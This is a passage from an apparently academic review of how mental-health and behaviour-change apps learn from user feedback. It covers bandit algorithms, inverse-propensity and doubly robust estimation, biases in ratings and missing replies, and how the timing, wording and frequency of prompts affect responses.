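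The clearest evidence that choices can drift away from a user's own goal comes from HabitLab, a browser extension for people who want to spend less time on sites such as Facebook. In *Not Now, Ask Later*, Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021) first showed 14,834 users a random intervention, or none, on each visit to Facebook. The median visit lasted 199 seconds with no intervention, 185 with an easy one such as a timer, 161 with a medium one and 135 with a hard one, such as a countdown that closes the tab. When users could choose the difficulty themselves, most chose some intervention at first, but among the 1,240 who made at least 200 choices, 73% were choosing none by the 200th.

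These choices were also very predictable. Assuming that users would repeat their last answer was right 93% of the time, even when the system asked only once a week. A system judged on how well it predicted preferences would therefore have scored well by learning not to intervene with most of these users. That might have been what they wanted, since some may have installed HabitLab to get through a deadline that had since passed. But when Kovacs and colleagues let users choose when to be asked again, the most common answer was no intervention now and ask again on the next visit. Few of them then went back to harder interventions. Postponing seems to have let people skip the intervention while keeping the goal, and logging it as a plain refusal would lose that distinction.

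A refusal can also reflect the user's situation at the time. *MindShift* (2023) tested an app that uses a language model to write messages persuading people to put down their phones. Compared with a simpler version of the app, one style of message raised acceptance by 5.8 percentage points when users felt inert and 3.6 when they were bored. A comforting style raised it by 5.6 points when users weren't in the middle of an activity, but no style made a significant difference when they were in the middle of one. Some apparent refusals are only delays. *Micro-Health Interventions* found that participants sometimes completed a prompt well after receiving it. An app that waited only a few minutes would count those completions as failures.

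The recommender in *Mobile Sensing and Support for People With Depression* started with general assumptions, such as that more than 14 hours at home on a weekday is a lot, and later adjusted them to what each person did. This is a particular risk in depression, because if someone has withdrawn from other people, the system could treat that symptom as their normal behaviour.

Users' choices still carry some information about benefit. *Just Do Something* (Tong, Mauriello and colleagues, 2023) tested a browser extension that prompted online workers to take a short break from stress. One group did whatever came to mind, a second received random exercises from a pool of 160, and a third received exercises from a bandit that learned from reported changes in stress. The first and third groups got more immediate relief than the random group, with no clear difference between them. No group's stress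 improved significantly over the four weeks compared with a control group. The evidence on immediate relief is shaky, because only 58 people remained in that analysis, 13 of them in the random group and 14 in the bandit group. The team also discarded more than half of the logged exercises, because of missing data or a glitch that had put people in the wrong group.

An earlier system, *PopTherapy* (Paredes, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, 2014), offered stress exercises built on popular web applications. According to Tong and colleagues, the algorithm's choices reduced stress more than users' own choices from the same set. People may choose better when they can do anything they like than when they have to pick from a designer's list, but the two studies differ in too many ways to settle that.

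### Randomised offers and inverse-propensity weighting

If the app offers breathing mostly on calm afternoons and walks mostly on stressed ones, the two activities' acceptance rates aren't comparable. In this invented log of 200 offers, half the afternoons were calm. The app offered breathing on 80% of the calm afternoons and 20% of the stressed ones. It offered a walk on the rest.

| | Accepted, calm | Accepted, stressed | Raw rate | Weighted rate |
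|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | 48 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 54% | 45% |
| Walk | 14 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 46% | 55% |

The walk does better on both kinds of afternoon, by 70% to 60% and 40% to 30%, yet breathing has the higher raw rate because the app mostly offered it when people were likely to accept anything. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each reward by the probability of the offer that produced it:

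estimate for *a* = (1/*n*) Σ 1(*A*ₜ = *a*) *R*ₜ / *p*ₜ.

Here *p*ₜ is the app's probability of making the offer it made at decision point *t*, and 1(*A*ₜ = *a*) is 1 if the offer was *a* and 0 otherwise. An acceptance of breathing on a calm afternoon counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and one on a stressed afternoon counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The weighted acceptance rate is (48 × 1.25 + 6 × 5)/200 = 45%, which is what the app would have recorded if it had offered breathing every time.

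The method works only if every option had some chance of being offered and the app recorded that chance. Thompson sampling meets the first condition as long as no option's probability falls to zero, and its probabilities can be computed, like the 35% for the walk in the earlier example. An algorithm that always offers the option it currently rates highest fails the first condition, and reweighting can't make up for the missing responses to the other options. Very small probabilities also make the estimate unreliable, because a single acceptance of something offered 1% of the time counts 100 times and can dominate the result.

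Randomisation also makes badly timed offers less of a problem, because meetings then interrupt offers of breathing exercises and walks equally often. It doesn't stop people from favouring easy exercises. Even an accurate acceptance rate doesn't measure whether an exercise helps, and a later section covers trials in which people followed an app's advice without lasting gain. But the same weighting works for other rewards, so designers who also record stress an hour later can estimate which offers reduce it.

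### Learning emotion regulation from phone diaries

Researchers often have only past records without any randomisation. In 2020, one team used such records to build a recommender for emotion regulation, the things people do to change how they feel, such as distracting themselves or reappraising a thought. The data came from 114 people with high social anxiety. For five weeks, a phone app prompted them up to six times a day to report their emotional state, where they were, who they were with, and which of 19 strategies they had used, if any. The reward was the strategy's effectiveness, which in a diary study depends on the participant's own account.

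The participants had chosen the strategies themselves, so there were no recorded probabilities to divide by, and the team had to estimate them. The team's best method was a doubly robust estimator, which combines estimated probabilities with a model that predicts the reward. It starts with the predicted reward for the recommended strategy. If the person used that strategy, it adds the prediction error divided by the estimated probability. Suppose the model predicts 5 for distraction, but people use distraction a quarter of the time and then report 7. Those records each score 5 + 2/0.25 = 13 and the others score 5, so the average is 7, the correct figure. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is right on average if either the reward model or the probabilities are right.

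The doubly robust approach performed significantly better than the baseline methods. A later analysis of the diaries compared a contextual recommender with random recommendations, with always recommending cognitive reappraisal, and with what participants had actually done. The contextual recommender beat all three alternatives when it chose among the ten most-used individual strategies, but it was not the best when the researchers grouped strategies into broad categories.

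These are estimates of what would have happened, because no participant received a recommendation. They also assume that the diaries captured the reasons for people's choices. If people tried reappraisal only on days when they already felt able to cope, and nothing in the data reflected that, reappraisal would look more effective than it is.

### The Ginger recommenders

Ginger is a mental health app that people get through an employer or health plan. It offers coaching by text message, therapy, and a library of more than 200 "content cards", which are short meditations, videos, readings and exercises. *Content Recommendation Systems in Web-Based Mental Health Care* (Chaturvedi, Aylward and colleagues, 2023) evaluated Ginger's recommendations using records from 14,018 users over 68 days in 2021. All the authors worked for Headspace Health, which ran Ginger.

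The app used two recommenders, neither of which learned from users' reactions to the cards. The first matched cards to the problems users ticked when they signed up, using coaches' judgements of which cards suit which problems. The second compared the text of a user's coaching conversation with the card descriptions and recommended the closest matches. The app recommended random cards when it could use neither method.

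The main measure was the share of opened cards that users completed. It was 46.9% for recommendations based on conversations, 42.1% for those based on sign-up answers, and 37.1% for random cards. But the app did not assign the methods at random. Users got conversation-based cards only if they had had a conversation of more than 15 messages with a coach in the past 60 days. They got random cards if they had no such conversation and had answered "something else" to both sign-up questions. The users who got conversation-based cards were probably more committed to begin with, and Chaturvedi and colleagues say that their results do not support causal conclusions.

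Completion also leaves out everyone who saw a card and didn't open it. The team could not reliably estimate how often that happened, because the number of cards visible depends on screen size. The paper reports precision for the top five cards, which is usually the share of those five that are relevant to the user. Random cards scored 0.165 on this measure, close to conversation-based cards (0.169) and above sign-up-based cards (0.149).

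In a separate test, three coaches judged recommendations for 110 conversations without seeing how users responded. They rated conversation-based cards relevant more often than random ones at every conversation length. For the longest conversations, the rates were 75% and 56%. None of these differences was statistically significant on its own after correction for multiple comparisons.

Cards that human coaches sent as homework had a completion rate of 36.9%, compared with 42.6% for cards in the recommendation section. This difference is weak evidence that the software was better than the coaches at choosing what users needed. The recommendations were at the top of the self-care tab, while users had to scroll back through their messages to find homework, and coaches may have assigned harder material. Chaturvedi and colleagues doubt that placement explains much, because the home screen took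 fewer taps to reach and still had a lower completion rate. The study did not measure whether any of the cards improved users' health.

### Users who steer the algorithm

A click or a refusal can be an instruction to the algorithm as well as evidence about an exercise. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player that drew songs at random from the same pool for everyone. They told some participants that the algorithm gave more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it gave more weight to listening time. Among the 657 people analysed, the first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. The songs couldn't explain the difference, so it must have come from what people believed about the algorithm. Participants who expected personal recommendations at the end also behaved differently from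 those who didn't. Nearly half of all participants said they steered algorithms in daily life, some by ignoring things they liked to avoid being shown too much of the same.

*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 34 users of Chinese social media platforms, mostly aged 18 to 25, about how they shape their feeds. Twenty-one used the "Not interested" button, a form of explicit feedback. Twenty deliberately ignored or swiped past posts to send the same signal, and 19 ran searches to change what the platform showed them. One man deliberately spent longer on snowboarding videos than on badminton, an interest the platform had already identified. Li and colleagues call such behaviour intentional implicit feedback. Participants used it in 24 of the 29 instances where they described trying to make their feeds more varied, but mostly used the buttons when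 they wanted to get rid of offensive or low-quality posts.

Users' attempts to steer their recommendations often failed. One woman searched for exam centres and got posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious. Another moved on to a new anime series and searched for it, but kept getting merchandise for the old one.

Both studies concern entertainment, and people may steer a health app less if they use it for only a few minutes a day. But the same motives could still apply. A user might enjoy today's breathing exercise but dismiss it because accepting it could mean getting it every afternoon. Users could also steer the app by marking exercises complete. In the extension that Tong and colleagues tested, clicking "Done" counted as completing an exercise, so someone who wanted more exercises of that kind could click it without doing the exercise.

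## What a rating measures and who gives one

People rate exercises highly for reasons other than whether the exercises helped, and many people never give a rating. Either problem can cause errors in an algorithm that treats helpfulness ratings as a measure of benefit, and collecting more ratings of the same kind fixes neither. A rating still seems less ambiguous than a click, because the user is answering a question.

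### An experiment with five kinds of message

*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of producing a daily message that encourages physical activity. The 54 participants were mostly young people at a university, with an average age of 21.7. Each day for four weeks, at a time they had picked, they reported their mood and stress, answered questions about their confidence and motivation, and wrote a few lines about their day. The app then chose one of the five methods at random, sent a message, and asked them to rate its helpfulness from 1 to 5. The study's bandits learned only from that rating.

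Every message used one of four techniques. It asked the user to track their activity, described the benefits of exercise (gain-framing), described the disadvantages of inactivity (loss-framing), or compared the user with other people.

| Method | Source of the technique | Source of the wording | Ratings | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random template | Random draw | Psychologists' template | 181 | 2.62 |
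| Bandit template | Bandit | Psychologists' template | 191 | 2.76 |
| Language model | Language model | Language model | 188 | 3.79 |
| Language model with history | Language model with access to the user's recent messages and ratings | Language model | 198 | 3.89 |
| Bandit plus language model | Bandit | Language model | 183 | 3.79 |

Messages worded by a language model scored about a point higher than templates. The bandit raised the templates' score by 0.14, about one standard error, so chance could explain the gain. The bandit did not raise the average for the language model's messages.

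The bandit was not in a position to do much better. Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, the technical paper on the same experiment, give its model of the expected rating for technique *a* as

*X*ᵀ*β* + *γ*ₐ,

where *X* describes the user's current state, *β* holds the weights for that state, and *γ*ₐ is a fixed amount for each technique. Like the low-mood weight in the stress app, the first term shifts every option equally and never affects the choice. The bandit could therefore learn which technique people rate highest on average, but not that one suits confident people and another suits hesitant ones. Going by the paper's estimates for the four techniques, always sending the best one would have beaten a random choice by about 0.3 points. A gain of 0.14 is what one might expect from a bandit that was still learning.

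In the paper's adjusted analysis, bandit templates score 0.10 points below random ones. But that analysis adjusts for the technique, which is the only thing the bandit chooses, so the adjustment removes any gain from choosing well.

The same adjustment is more useful for comparing techniques. Gain-framed messages averaged 3.74 and self-monitoring prompts 3.22, but adjustment reduces the gap from 0.52 to 0.23. The language models used gain-framing in 60% to 70% of the messages where they had a choice, and their messages scored well regardless of technique. An app that learned from the raw averages would have attributed some of the effect of the wording to gain-framing.

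### Why the language models scored higher

Hofer and colleagues think that participants mainly wanted the app to acknowledge what they had written, which the templates did not do. In interviews with nine participants, one said, "I gave this whole message for like nothing." Another wrote a whole paragraph and got a request to enter the number of minutes walked, but was pleased on other days when the reply addressed each of the four things they had mentioned. On this account, people who are invited to write expect a proportionate reply, and no choice of technique makes up for a template that doesn't reflect what they wrote. Variety may also have helped, since there were only four templates and someone who took part every day would have seen each about three times.

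The experiment can't separate these explanations. Song and colleagues point out that the language models' messages were much longer than the templates, and that users may take length alone as a sign of personal attention. A better test would include language-model messages that were just as long but ignored what the user had written that day.

Participants rated each message straight after reading it, so the rating couldn't reflect whether the message got them walking. Song and colleagues call the rating "message acceptance" and describe it as how appropriate, relatable or useful the message seemed. They label the top of the scale "very helpful" in one place and "liked very much" in another. For the stress app, the equivalent question would be closer to "Did you like it?" than "Did it help?"

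People's opinions of a message also changed when they learned where it came from. The nine interviewees ranked up to ten of their own messages from best to worst, heard how each method worked, and ranked the same messages again. The average position of messages from the plain language model worsened from 3.49 to 4.12, while that of bandit templates improved from 7.23 to 6.64. Messages from language models still ranked well ahead of templates both times. Hofer and colleagues suggest that a sophisticated-sounding method raises expectations that its messages then fail to meet. This is plausible, but nine people is very few, and no group ranked the messages twice without an explanation in between, so some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency.

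### Do higher ratings go with better health?

Song and colleagues also surveyed participants about their motivation to exercise, using 24 questions before and after the four weeks. Only 28 people completed both surveys. On a scale from 0 to 4, their agreement fell by 0.68 for "I feel guilty when I don't exercise" and rose by 0.46 for "I think exercising is a waste of time". Neither change was statistically significant after correction for the number of questions, and the final survey took place during the exam period. Because every participant received a mixture of all five kinds of message, the survey could not have shown whether the better-rated kinds improved motivation more.

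*Pursuing clarity of purpose and generalizable research practices for mental health apps* (Hyllested Pedersen, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of Glasgow, includes two studies of ratings given after app exercises. In the first, 63 UK adults with low wellbeing had three weeks to listen to as many of 21 mindfulness recordings as they liked. After each one, they rated how enjoyable and meaningful it was, whether they would repeat it, how it affected their wellbeing and stress, and how much effort it took. The five ratings other than effort rose and fell together so closely that a single combined rating captured 92% of their variation. Participants may have had one overall reaction and reported it five times, which would limit what an app can gain by asking separate questions. People with a higher average combined rating did not improve significantly more in wellbeing, and the rating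 did not predict changes in stress.

The second study had 113 participants, who completed 685 exercises over two weeks. Ratings of satisfaction, cheerfulness and wellbeing were closely related, but ratings of stress relief were largely separate, a clearer distinction than in the first study. People who gave higher ratings for satisfaction, cheerfulness and wellbeing had larger falls in stress by the end, by roughly one point on a 40-point scale for each standard deviation in ratings. Their wellbeing also tended to improve more, but not significantly. Ratings of stress relief predicted neither outcome, even though that question seems the closest to what the stress scale measures.

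These links are tentative. Hyllested Pedersen started with a long list of possible predictors and removed them one at a time until the model stopped improving. This method tends to make the remaining predictors look more reliable than they are. Neither wellbeing nor stress changed significantly across the group as a whole.

*Pilot study of psychotherapeutic text messaging for depression* (Pfeiffer, Henry and colleagues, 2017), a larger study, found a similar link between satisfaction and improvement. Its 190 US adult participants had an average PHQ-9 score of 19.4, near the border between moderately severe and severe depression. They received a message six days a week for 12 weeks and rated each one. Each week, the software randomly picked one of three therapeutic approaches for the messages: acceptance and commitment therapy, which encourages people to make room for difficult feelings while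 doing what matters to them; behavioural activation, which encourages rewarding activities; or cognitive restructuring, which challenges unhelpful thoughts.

Participants who gave higher satisfaction ratings had larger falls in PHQ-9 score at six weeks. The messages may have worked better for people who liked them, but people who were already recovering may also have rated the messages more highly. The study had no group without messages, and the average fall of 2.9 points at six weeks is about what the trout lesson produced in four weeks. Only 45% of participants completed the six-week survey and 35% the final one.

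Even a firm link of this kind would not show that a bandit can learn from the ratings. Suppose one user rates every message 5 and their PHQ-9 score falls by 6 points, while another rates every message 3 and theirs falls by 2. Ratings correlate perfectly with improvement across the two users, but each user rates every message the same, so the ratings give the bandit no basis for choosing one message over another.

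In the text-message study, average satisfaction did not differ between the three approaches, so a bandit maximising it would have had no basis for choosing between them. Yet among the 30 people with the most severe depression, those who received more weeks of behavioural activation improved less by week 12. With so few people and several comparisons, that could easily be chance, but if the effect is real, average satisfaction did not reveal it.

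### Mood, personal scales and kindness

A rating also depends on how the user feels when giving it. In Song and colleagues' analysis, a mood 50 points better on a 100-point scale was associated with a rating about 0.3 points higher, more than twice the bandit's advantage over random templates. Ratings also fell by about a quarter of a point over the four weeks. Neither effect biases the comparison between the five methods, because the app chose among them at random every day. But if an app mostly suggested walks to people in a low mood, walks would get lower ratings for that reason alone, and the algorithm would underestimate their appeal unless its model included mood.

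A system can ask users how they feel some time after a message instead of asking them to rate it, but the rest of their day then affects the answer. Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing digital mental health*, analysed data from 373 US adults in a 60-day text-message programme called StayWell. Each day the software randomly sent one of six kinds of coping tip or no tip, and three hours later it asked, "What is your mood right now from 1 to 9?" Compared with no tip, none of the six kinds raised average mood by more than 0.06 points. People reported slightly better moods later in the day, and lower moods if they were struggling to meet basic needs. Moods varied with a standard deviation of 1.92, so one report contains almost no information about the effect of the tip before it. The researchers could estimate such small effects only because they had many thousands of reports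 and could compare them with reports from days without a tip.

People also use rating scales differently. Suppose a generous user rates a breathing exercise 9 out of 10 and a walk 8, while a strict user rates them 4 and 3. Both rate breathing one point higher. But if the app counts anything above 6 as a success, both exercises succeed with the first user and fail with the second, and the app has no basis for choosing between them for either user. *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions* (2020), the emotion-regulation study that learned from phone diaries, also applied one cut-off to everyone, converting effectiveness ratings from 0 to 10 into successes and failures by comparing them with the average across all users.

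Subtracting each user's own average solves this problem. Breathing then scores +0.5 and the walk −0.5 for both people. The adjustment needs several ratings from each user before their average is reliable, and it hides any real difference in how much the exercises help the two people overall. That loss doesn't matter when the app is only choosing between exercises for one person, but it does if the app is also deciding whether to offer any exercise at all.

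The Glasgow data showed large differences between people. On a scale from 0 to 1, one participant's ratings had a reliability of 0.22, while the average over the whole sample had a reliability of 0.99. An app can therefore get stable averages by pooling ratings from many users, although a stable average can still measure the wrong thing. To learn one user's preferences, it has to work with that person's noisier ratings.

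Some people may give high ratings out of politeness. In the second Glasgow study, people who scored higher on agreeableness in a personality questionnaire gave higher ratings, and people who scored higher on honesty gave lower ones. This pattern appeared in all three groups of questions, and Hyllested Pedersen suspects that some participants rated exercises highly "out of kindness". The evidence is indirect because the questionnaire measured general traits and nobody checked whether a particular rating was sincere.

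Payment may also raise ratings. In the first Glasgow study, one group received a flat £10 and the other was paid for each recording they finished and rated, up to a limit. The second group's ratings were about a third of a standard deviation higher, which was only just statistically significant. If politeness or payment raised every rating equally, the ranking of exercises would stay the same, but it could change if users felt more need to be kind about some exercises than others, such as one that seemed to respond to their personal troubles.

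### When silence depends on the answer

The other difficulty is that people often don't give ratings. Kumar and colleagues received a rating after only 9.5% of assignments. Hofer and colleagues received 941 of a possible 1,512 ratings from their 54 active participants, but they paid people in stages and offered nothing for less than 14 days of participation. Another 39 people enrolled but never completed a daily assessment. Hofer and colleagues note that the participants who stayed gave plenty of low ratings, so not all of them were enthusiastic, but they may still have been more enthusiastic than the people who left.

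Missing ratings do harm mainly when they would have differed from the ones people gave, as they often would have. *PUID* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, describes how people tend to rate films they enjoyed and ignore those they disliked. Feedback is "missing not at random" when whether it is missing depends on what it would have been.

For *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012), researchers asked 5,400 listeners on Yahoo's music service to rate songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, and compared these ratings with the same listeners' earlier ratings of songs they had chosen to rate. High ratings were much more common among the songs listeners had chosen.

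*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) notes that people with very good or very bad experiences are often more likely to leave a review than people in between. If both extremes reply equally often, the average rating may stay about right, but an exercise that most people found mildly useful will look as if users either loved it or hated it.

Missing answers can also reverse a ranking. Suppose exercise A helps 60% of users and exercise B helps 70%. Of the people A helped, 30% reply to "Did this help?", and everyone else replies 10% of the time. This could happen if A is a breathing exercise that brings quick relief while the phone is still in the user's hand, and B is a walk that ends with the phone in a pocket. With 1,000 users for each exercise and honest answers, the app receives these replies:

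| Exercise | Users helped | "Yes" replies | "No" replies | Silent | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 180 | 40 | 780 | 82% |
| B | 700 | 70 | 30 | 900 | 70% |

A appears 12 percentage points better when it is 10 points worse. A million users would give the same percentages, so more data would only make an algorithm more confident in the wrong choice.

The reversal depends on users replying differently to the two exercises. If the people B helped also replied 30% of the time, B would receive 210 yeses and 30 noes and appear to help 88% of users. Both measured success rates would be too high, but B would still rank first.

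### Correcting for missing replies

Inverse-propensity weighting, which can correct for uneven offers, can in principle correct for uneven replies too. Each reply counts for more if people in that position seldom reply:

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *oᵢyᵢ* / *pᵢ*.

*N* is the number of users who received the exercise, *oᵢ* is 1 if user *i* replied and 0 otherwise, *yᵢ* is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and *pᵢ* is the chance that user *i* would reply. Each yes to exercise A counts 1/0.3 times, which gives the correct estimate of (180/0.3)/1,000 = 60%. For B, the estimate is (70/0.1)/1,000 = 70%, which is also correct.

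The app sets the probabilities of its offers, but it has to estimate the chance that a user replies. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024), which applies the same weighting to errors in predicted ratings, states that the result is unbiased when the estimated reply probabilities are accurate. A small error can change the ranking. If the designers guess that 25% of the people helped by A reply, instead of 30%, the estimate for A rises to 72% and A overtakes B again.

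The designers do know that 22% of A's users replied in total. Dividing by that figure gives 82%, the same wrong answer as before, because it would be correct only if the people A helped and the people it didn't help were equally likely to reply. The correction needs a separate reply rate for each group. To calculate those rates, the designers would have to know how many of the 780 silent users A had helped, and with that number they would not need the correction.

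The replies themselves can't settle the matter, since very different situations produce the same data:

| Share of users A helped | Reply rate if helped | Reply rate if not helped | "Yes" replies | "No" replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 180 | 40 |
| 82% | 22% | 22% | 180 | 40 |
| 90% | 20% | 40% | 180 | 40 |

If the designers assume nothing about the users who gave no rating, they can conclude only that A helped between 18% and 96% of people, and B between 7% and 97%.

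Designers can partly correct for uneven reply rates using information they recorded before the offer. If calm users reply 20% of the time and stressed users 5%, the app can count each calm user's reply 5 times and each stressed user's reply 20 times. This works if, among equally stressed users, those the exercise helped are as likely to reply as those it didn't help. It fails if something the app didn't record affects both whether users reply and what they answer, as *PUID* also points out. Very large weights also make the estimate unreliable, as they do with offers. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) mentions capping the largest weights as one remedy, but says choosing appropriate probabilities "remains a major challenge".

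An alternative is to fill in the missing answers. *Contextual Bandit with Missing Rewards* (2020) groups similar situations and uses the groups to estimate missing rewards. On several real datasets, this consistently outperformed an ordinary contextual bandit. The estimates let the algorithm learn from every decision, which is useful when replies are scarce. But estimates based on the people who replied also reflect whatever is unusual about them. If the app assumed that 82% of A's silent users would have said yes, because 82% of those who replied did, its overall estimate for A would still be 82%.

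The surest way to learn about silent users is to get answers from some of them. If the designers contacted a random 100 of A's 780 silent users and all answered honestly, about 54 would say that A had helped. Applying that share to all 780 and adding the original 180 yeses gives a total close to 600, the true figure. In practice, some of the 100 would stay silent again, and the designers still wouldn't know whether A had helped them.

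### What happens when silence counts as zero

If an app skips the update when no rating arrives, it effectively treats silent users as if they would have answered like those who gave a rating, which produces the 82% for exercise A. Some designers might prefer to store a zero, reasoning that a user who liked the exercise would have replied.

In the example, this gives A a score of 180/1,000 = 0.18 and B a score of 70/1,000 = 0.07. A still wins, and by a larger ratio. The score has also changed its meaning, because it is now

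reply rate × average rating among those who replied.

When few people reply, an app can often raise this product more easily by getting more replies than by helping more people. Suppose exercise C helps only half of its users, but 40% of them reply, whether or not it helped. C scores 0.20 and beats A and B, although it helps the fewest people. The app's reward has then largely become an engagement signal, even though the app still asks how helpful the exercise was.

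A scale from 1 to 5 makes this worse, because even a complaint then scores higher than no reply, which counts as 0. If 40% of users reply to an irritating message with an average rating of 2, its score is 0.8. If 10% reply to an excellent message, all with a rating of 5, its score is 0.5. The algorithm would learn to send the irritating message. Rescaling the ratings so that 1 becomes 0 removes the advantage of the worst complaints, but a lukewarm rating still scores higher than no reply.

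A user may give no rating because the app has already worked. When planning the LowSalt4Life 2 trial, Gonzalez and colleagues recognised that participants who had changed their habits might use the app less in the final month, because they could choose low-salt food without it. If that app asked for ratings and scored a missing rating as zero, it would record those participants as failures.

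## How to ask for feedback

To try to get more answers, designers can change the question, its timing and how often the app asks it. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from ecological momentary assessment, in which researchers send people brief questions during daily life and call the share they answer "compliance". These researchers usually pay participants, so compliance is probably higher than an ordinary app could expect.

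### Wording

The stress app could ask any of these questions as an exercise ends, and each would train a different system:

| Question | What else affects the answer | What the app would come to favour |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you like it?" | How pleasant the exercise was | Breathing |
| "Did it help?" | How quickly the user noticed a change | The walk |
| "Do you feel better now?" | Anything else that just happened, such as a cancelled meeting | The walk |
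| "Do you want this again tomorrow?" | Tomorrow's diary, and boredom | Breathing, until the user tires of it |

None of them would capture the benefit of reframing, because it appears hours later. "How stressed are you right now?" could capture it, if the app asked in the evening and also on days without an exercise.

An app can ask several questions at once. *System Architecture for "Support Through Mobile Messaging and Digital Health Technology"* describes a text-message service for people with diabetes that invited pilot users to rate messages as "Like or Dislike", "Easy or Hard" and "Useful or Not Useful". Separate questions are worth the extra effort only if they rank the options differently. A designer could ask all the questions in a short pilot and then drop any that never change the ranking, as the smoking-message team did when it kept one question out of four.

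The wording of the answer options matters too. The student app in *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* suggested a task and asked, "Will you perform the given task at this moment?" Users could answer "Yes", "No" or "Yes, but not feasible right now". The researchers told them that "No" meant they disliked the task, and that the third answer meant their circumstances prevented it. With these options, the stress app could leave the walk's score unchanged when a meeting gets in the way, and record only that the timing was bad. In the student study, though, participants didn't have to do the task, so they could answer "Yes" without following through.

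### Answer format

People complete about the same share of surveys with sliders as with labelled scale points. In *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Businelle, Hébert and colleagues, 2024), 411 US adults used each format for two weeks and completed 83.8% of surveys with sliders and 84.3% with labelled points.

A thumbs up or down is quicker to give than a five-point rating, but it carries less information. If opinions follow a bell curve and the cutoff between yes and no is in the middle, about 157 yes-or-no answers detect a small difference between exercises as well as 100 exact scores do. The gap is somewhat smaller for five-point ratings, because they are coarser than exact scores. The gap is larger when nearly everyone answers yes, as people tend to with wellbeing exercises. For example, a user who gives breathing 5 and the walk 4 would probably give both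 a thumbs up.

Asking users to compare two exercises avoids the problem of personal scales. The generous and strict users in the earlier example would both choose breathing. However, the user has to remember both exercises, and the answer doesn't show whether either was better than doing nothing.

### Timing

The best time to ask for feedback is when the user is already looking at their phone. In *Understanding Longitudinal Ecological Momentary Assessment Completion*, Prochnow, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent young US adults surveys about once an hour, for four days every two weeks, for up to a year. Participants completed 77% of the surveys on average, and the odds of completion were 3.39 times as high if the phone's screen was on when the prompt arrived. Someone who answers 70% of prompts with the screen off would, at those odds, answer 89% with it on.

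The odds of people answering were 42% lower at sports facilities, 39% lower in restaurants and shops, and 22% lower while travelling. They were also 15% lower after people had reported higher stress. So a stress app that asks for feedback at fixed times will tend to miss people when they are stressed or exercising. If it asks when an exercise ends, it will get more answers about breathing exercises, which people do with the phone in hand, than about walks.

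Sensors can help choose when to ask. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, a nine-day study of 626 people in four European countries, an activity tracker triggered some prompts after 20 minutes of sitting or five minutes of walking or running. The odds of an answer were 21% lower for prompts sent at random times than for these triggered prompts. The stress app could likewise wait until the phone detects that a walk has ended.

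Software can also learn when a person is receptive, or able to take in a message and act on it. *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* (Mishra, Künzler and colleagues, 2020) tested this for three weeks with 83 users of Ally, a chatbot that encourages walking. The app randomly chose whether to send each message at a random time or at a time picked by a model. One model was trained on an earlier study's data and never changed, while an adaptive model kept learning about each user and came into use after a week. The models improved receptivity by up to 40%. Over the three weeks, users responded less to randomly timed messages and more to those timed by the adaptive model.

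An earlier trial, *The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications on Usage*, randomised 77 people to three versions of a stress-management app and found that notifications timed by sensors did no better than ordinary daily ones. Mishra and colleagues suggest that its model used less informative sensor data and had too little data from each person. Their own result is stronger evidence because each user received messages timed in different ways. But it concerns replies to a chatbot about walking, and people may respond differently to a request for a rating.

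An app that asks for feedback only at receptive moments would get answers mostly from people who are calm and not busy. To check for this bias, it could send a fraction of its questions at random times and compare those answers with the rest.

A longer delay lets slower benefits appear, but it also gives the rest of the day more time to affect the answer. If the user's evening stress varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the app would need about 65 evenings with each exercise to distinguish reframing's 0.9-point benefit from breathing's 0.2 with reasonable confidence. An end-of-week question is worse for comparing exercises because it relies on memory and blends several of them. It works for asking about the app as a whole, such as whether it interrupts too often.

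### Frequency and length

Several experiments have randomly assigned people to more or fewer prompts, or to longer or shorter surveys. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance* (Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke, 2021) reports two of them and summarises earlier ones by Stone and colleagues and by Eisele and colleagues.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Response | Burden |
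|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone and colleagues | 91 people with chronic pain, 14 days | 3, 6 or 12 surveys a day | No difference | Higher with more surveys |
| Eisele and colleagues | 152 students, 14 days | 3, 6 or 9 surveys a day | No difference | No difference |
| Eisele and colleagues | The same students | 30 or 60 questions | Lower with 60 | Higher with 60 |
| Hasselhorn and colleagues | 313 students, 7 days | 3 or 9 surveys a day | No difference | Higher with 9 |
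| Hasselhorn and colleagues | 282 students, 14 days | 33 or 82 questions | No difference | No difference |
| Businelle and colleagues | 411 adults, 28 days | 2 or 4 surveys a day | 82% and 85%, not significant | More people with 4 said it was too many |

In these experiments, extra prompts annoyed people more often than they reduced the response rate. This doesn't justify sending more prompts in an app, because paid volunteers who have agreed to take part for two weeks will tolerate a lot. Even in Prochnow and colleagues' year-long study, which paid up to $100 a month, half the participants left before the end.

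In the second experiment by Hasselhorn and colleagues, students given the 82-question survey answered as often as the others and found it no more of a burden, but their reported moods varied less from one survey to the next. They may have been answering with less thought. A learning algorithm depends on that variation, so an app that asks too many questions could keep its response rate and still learn less.

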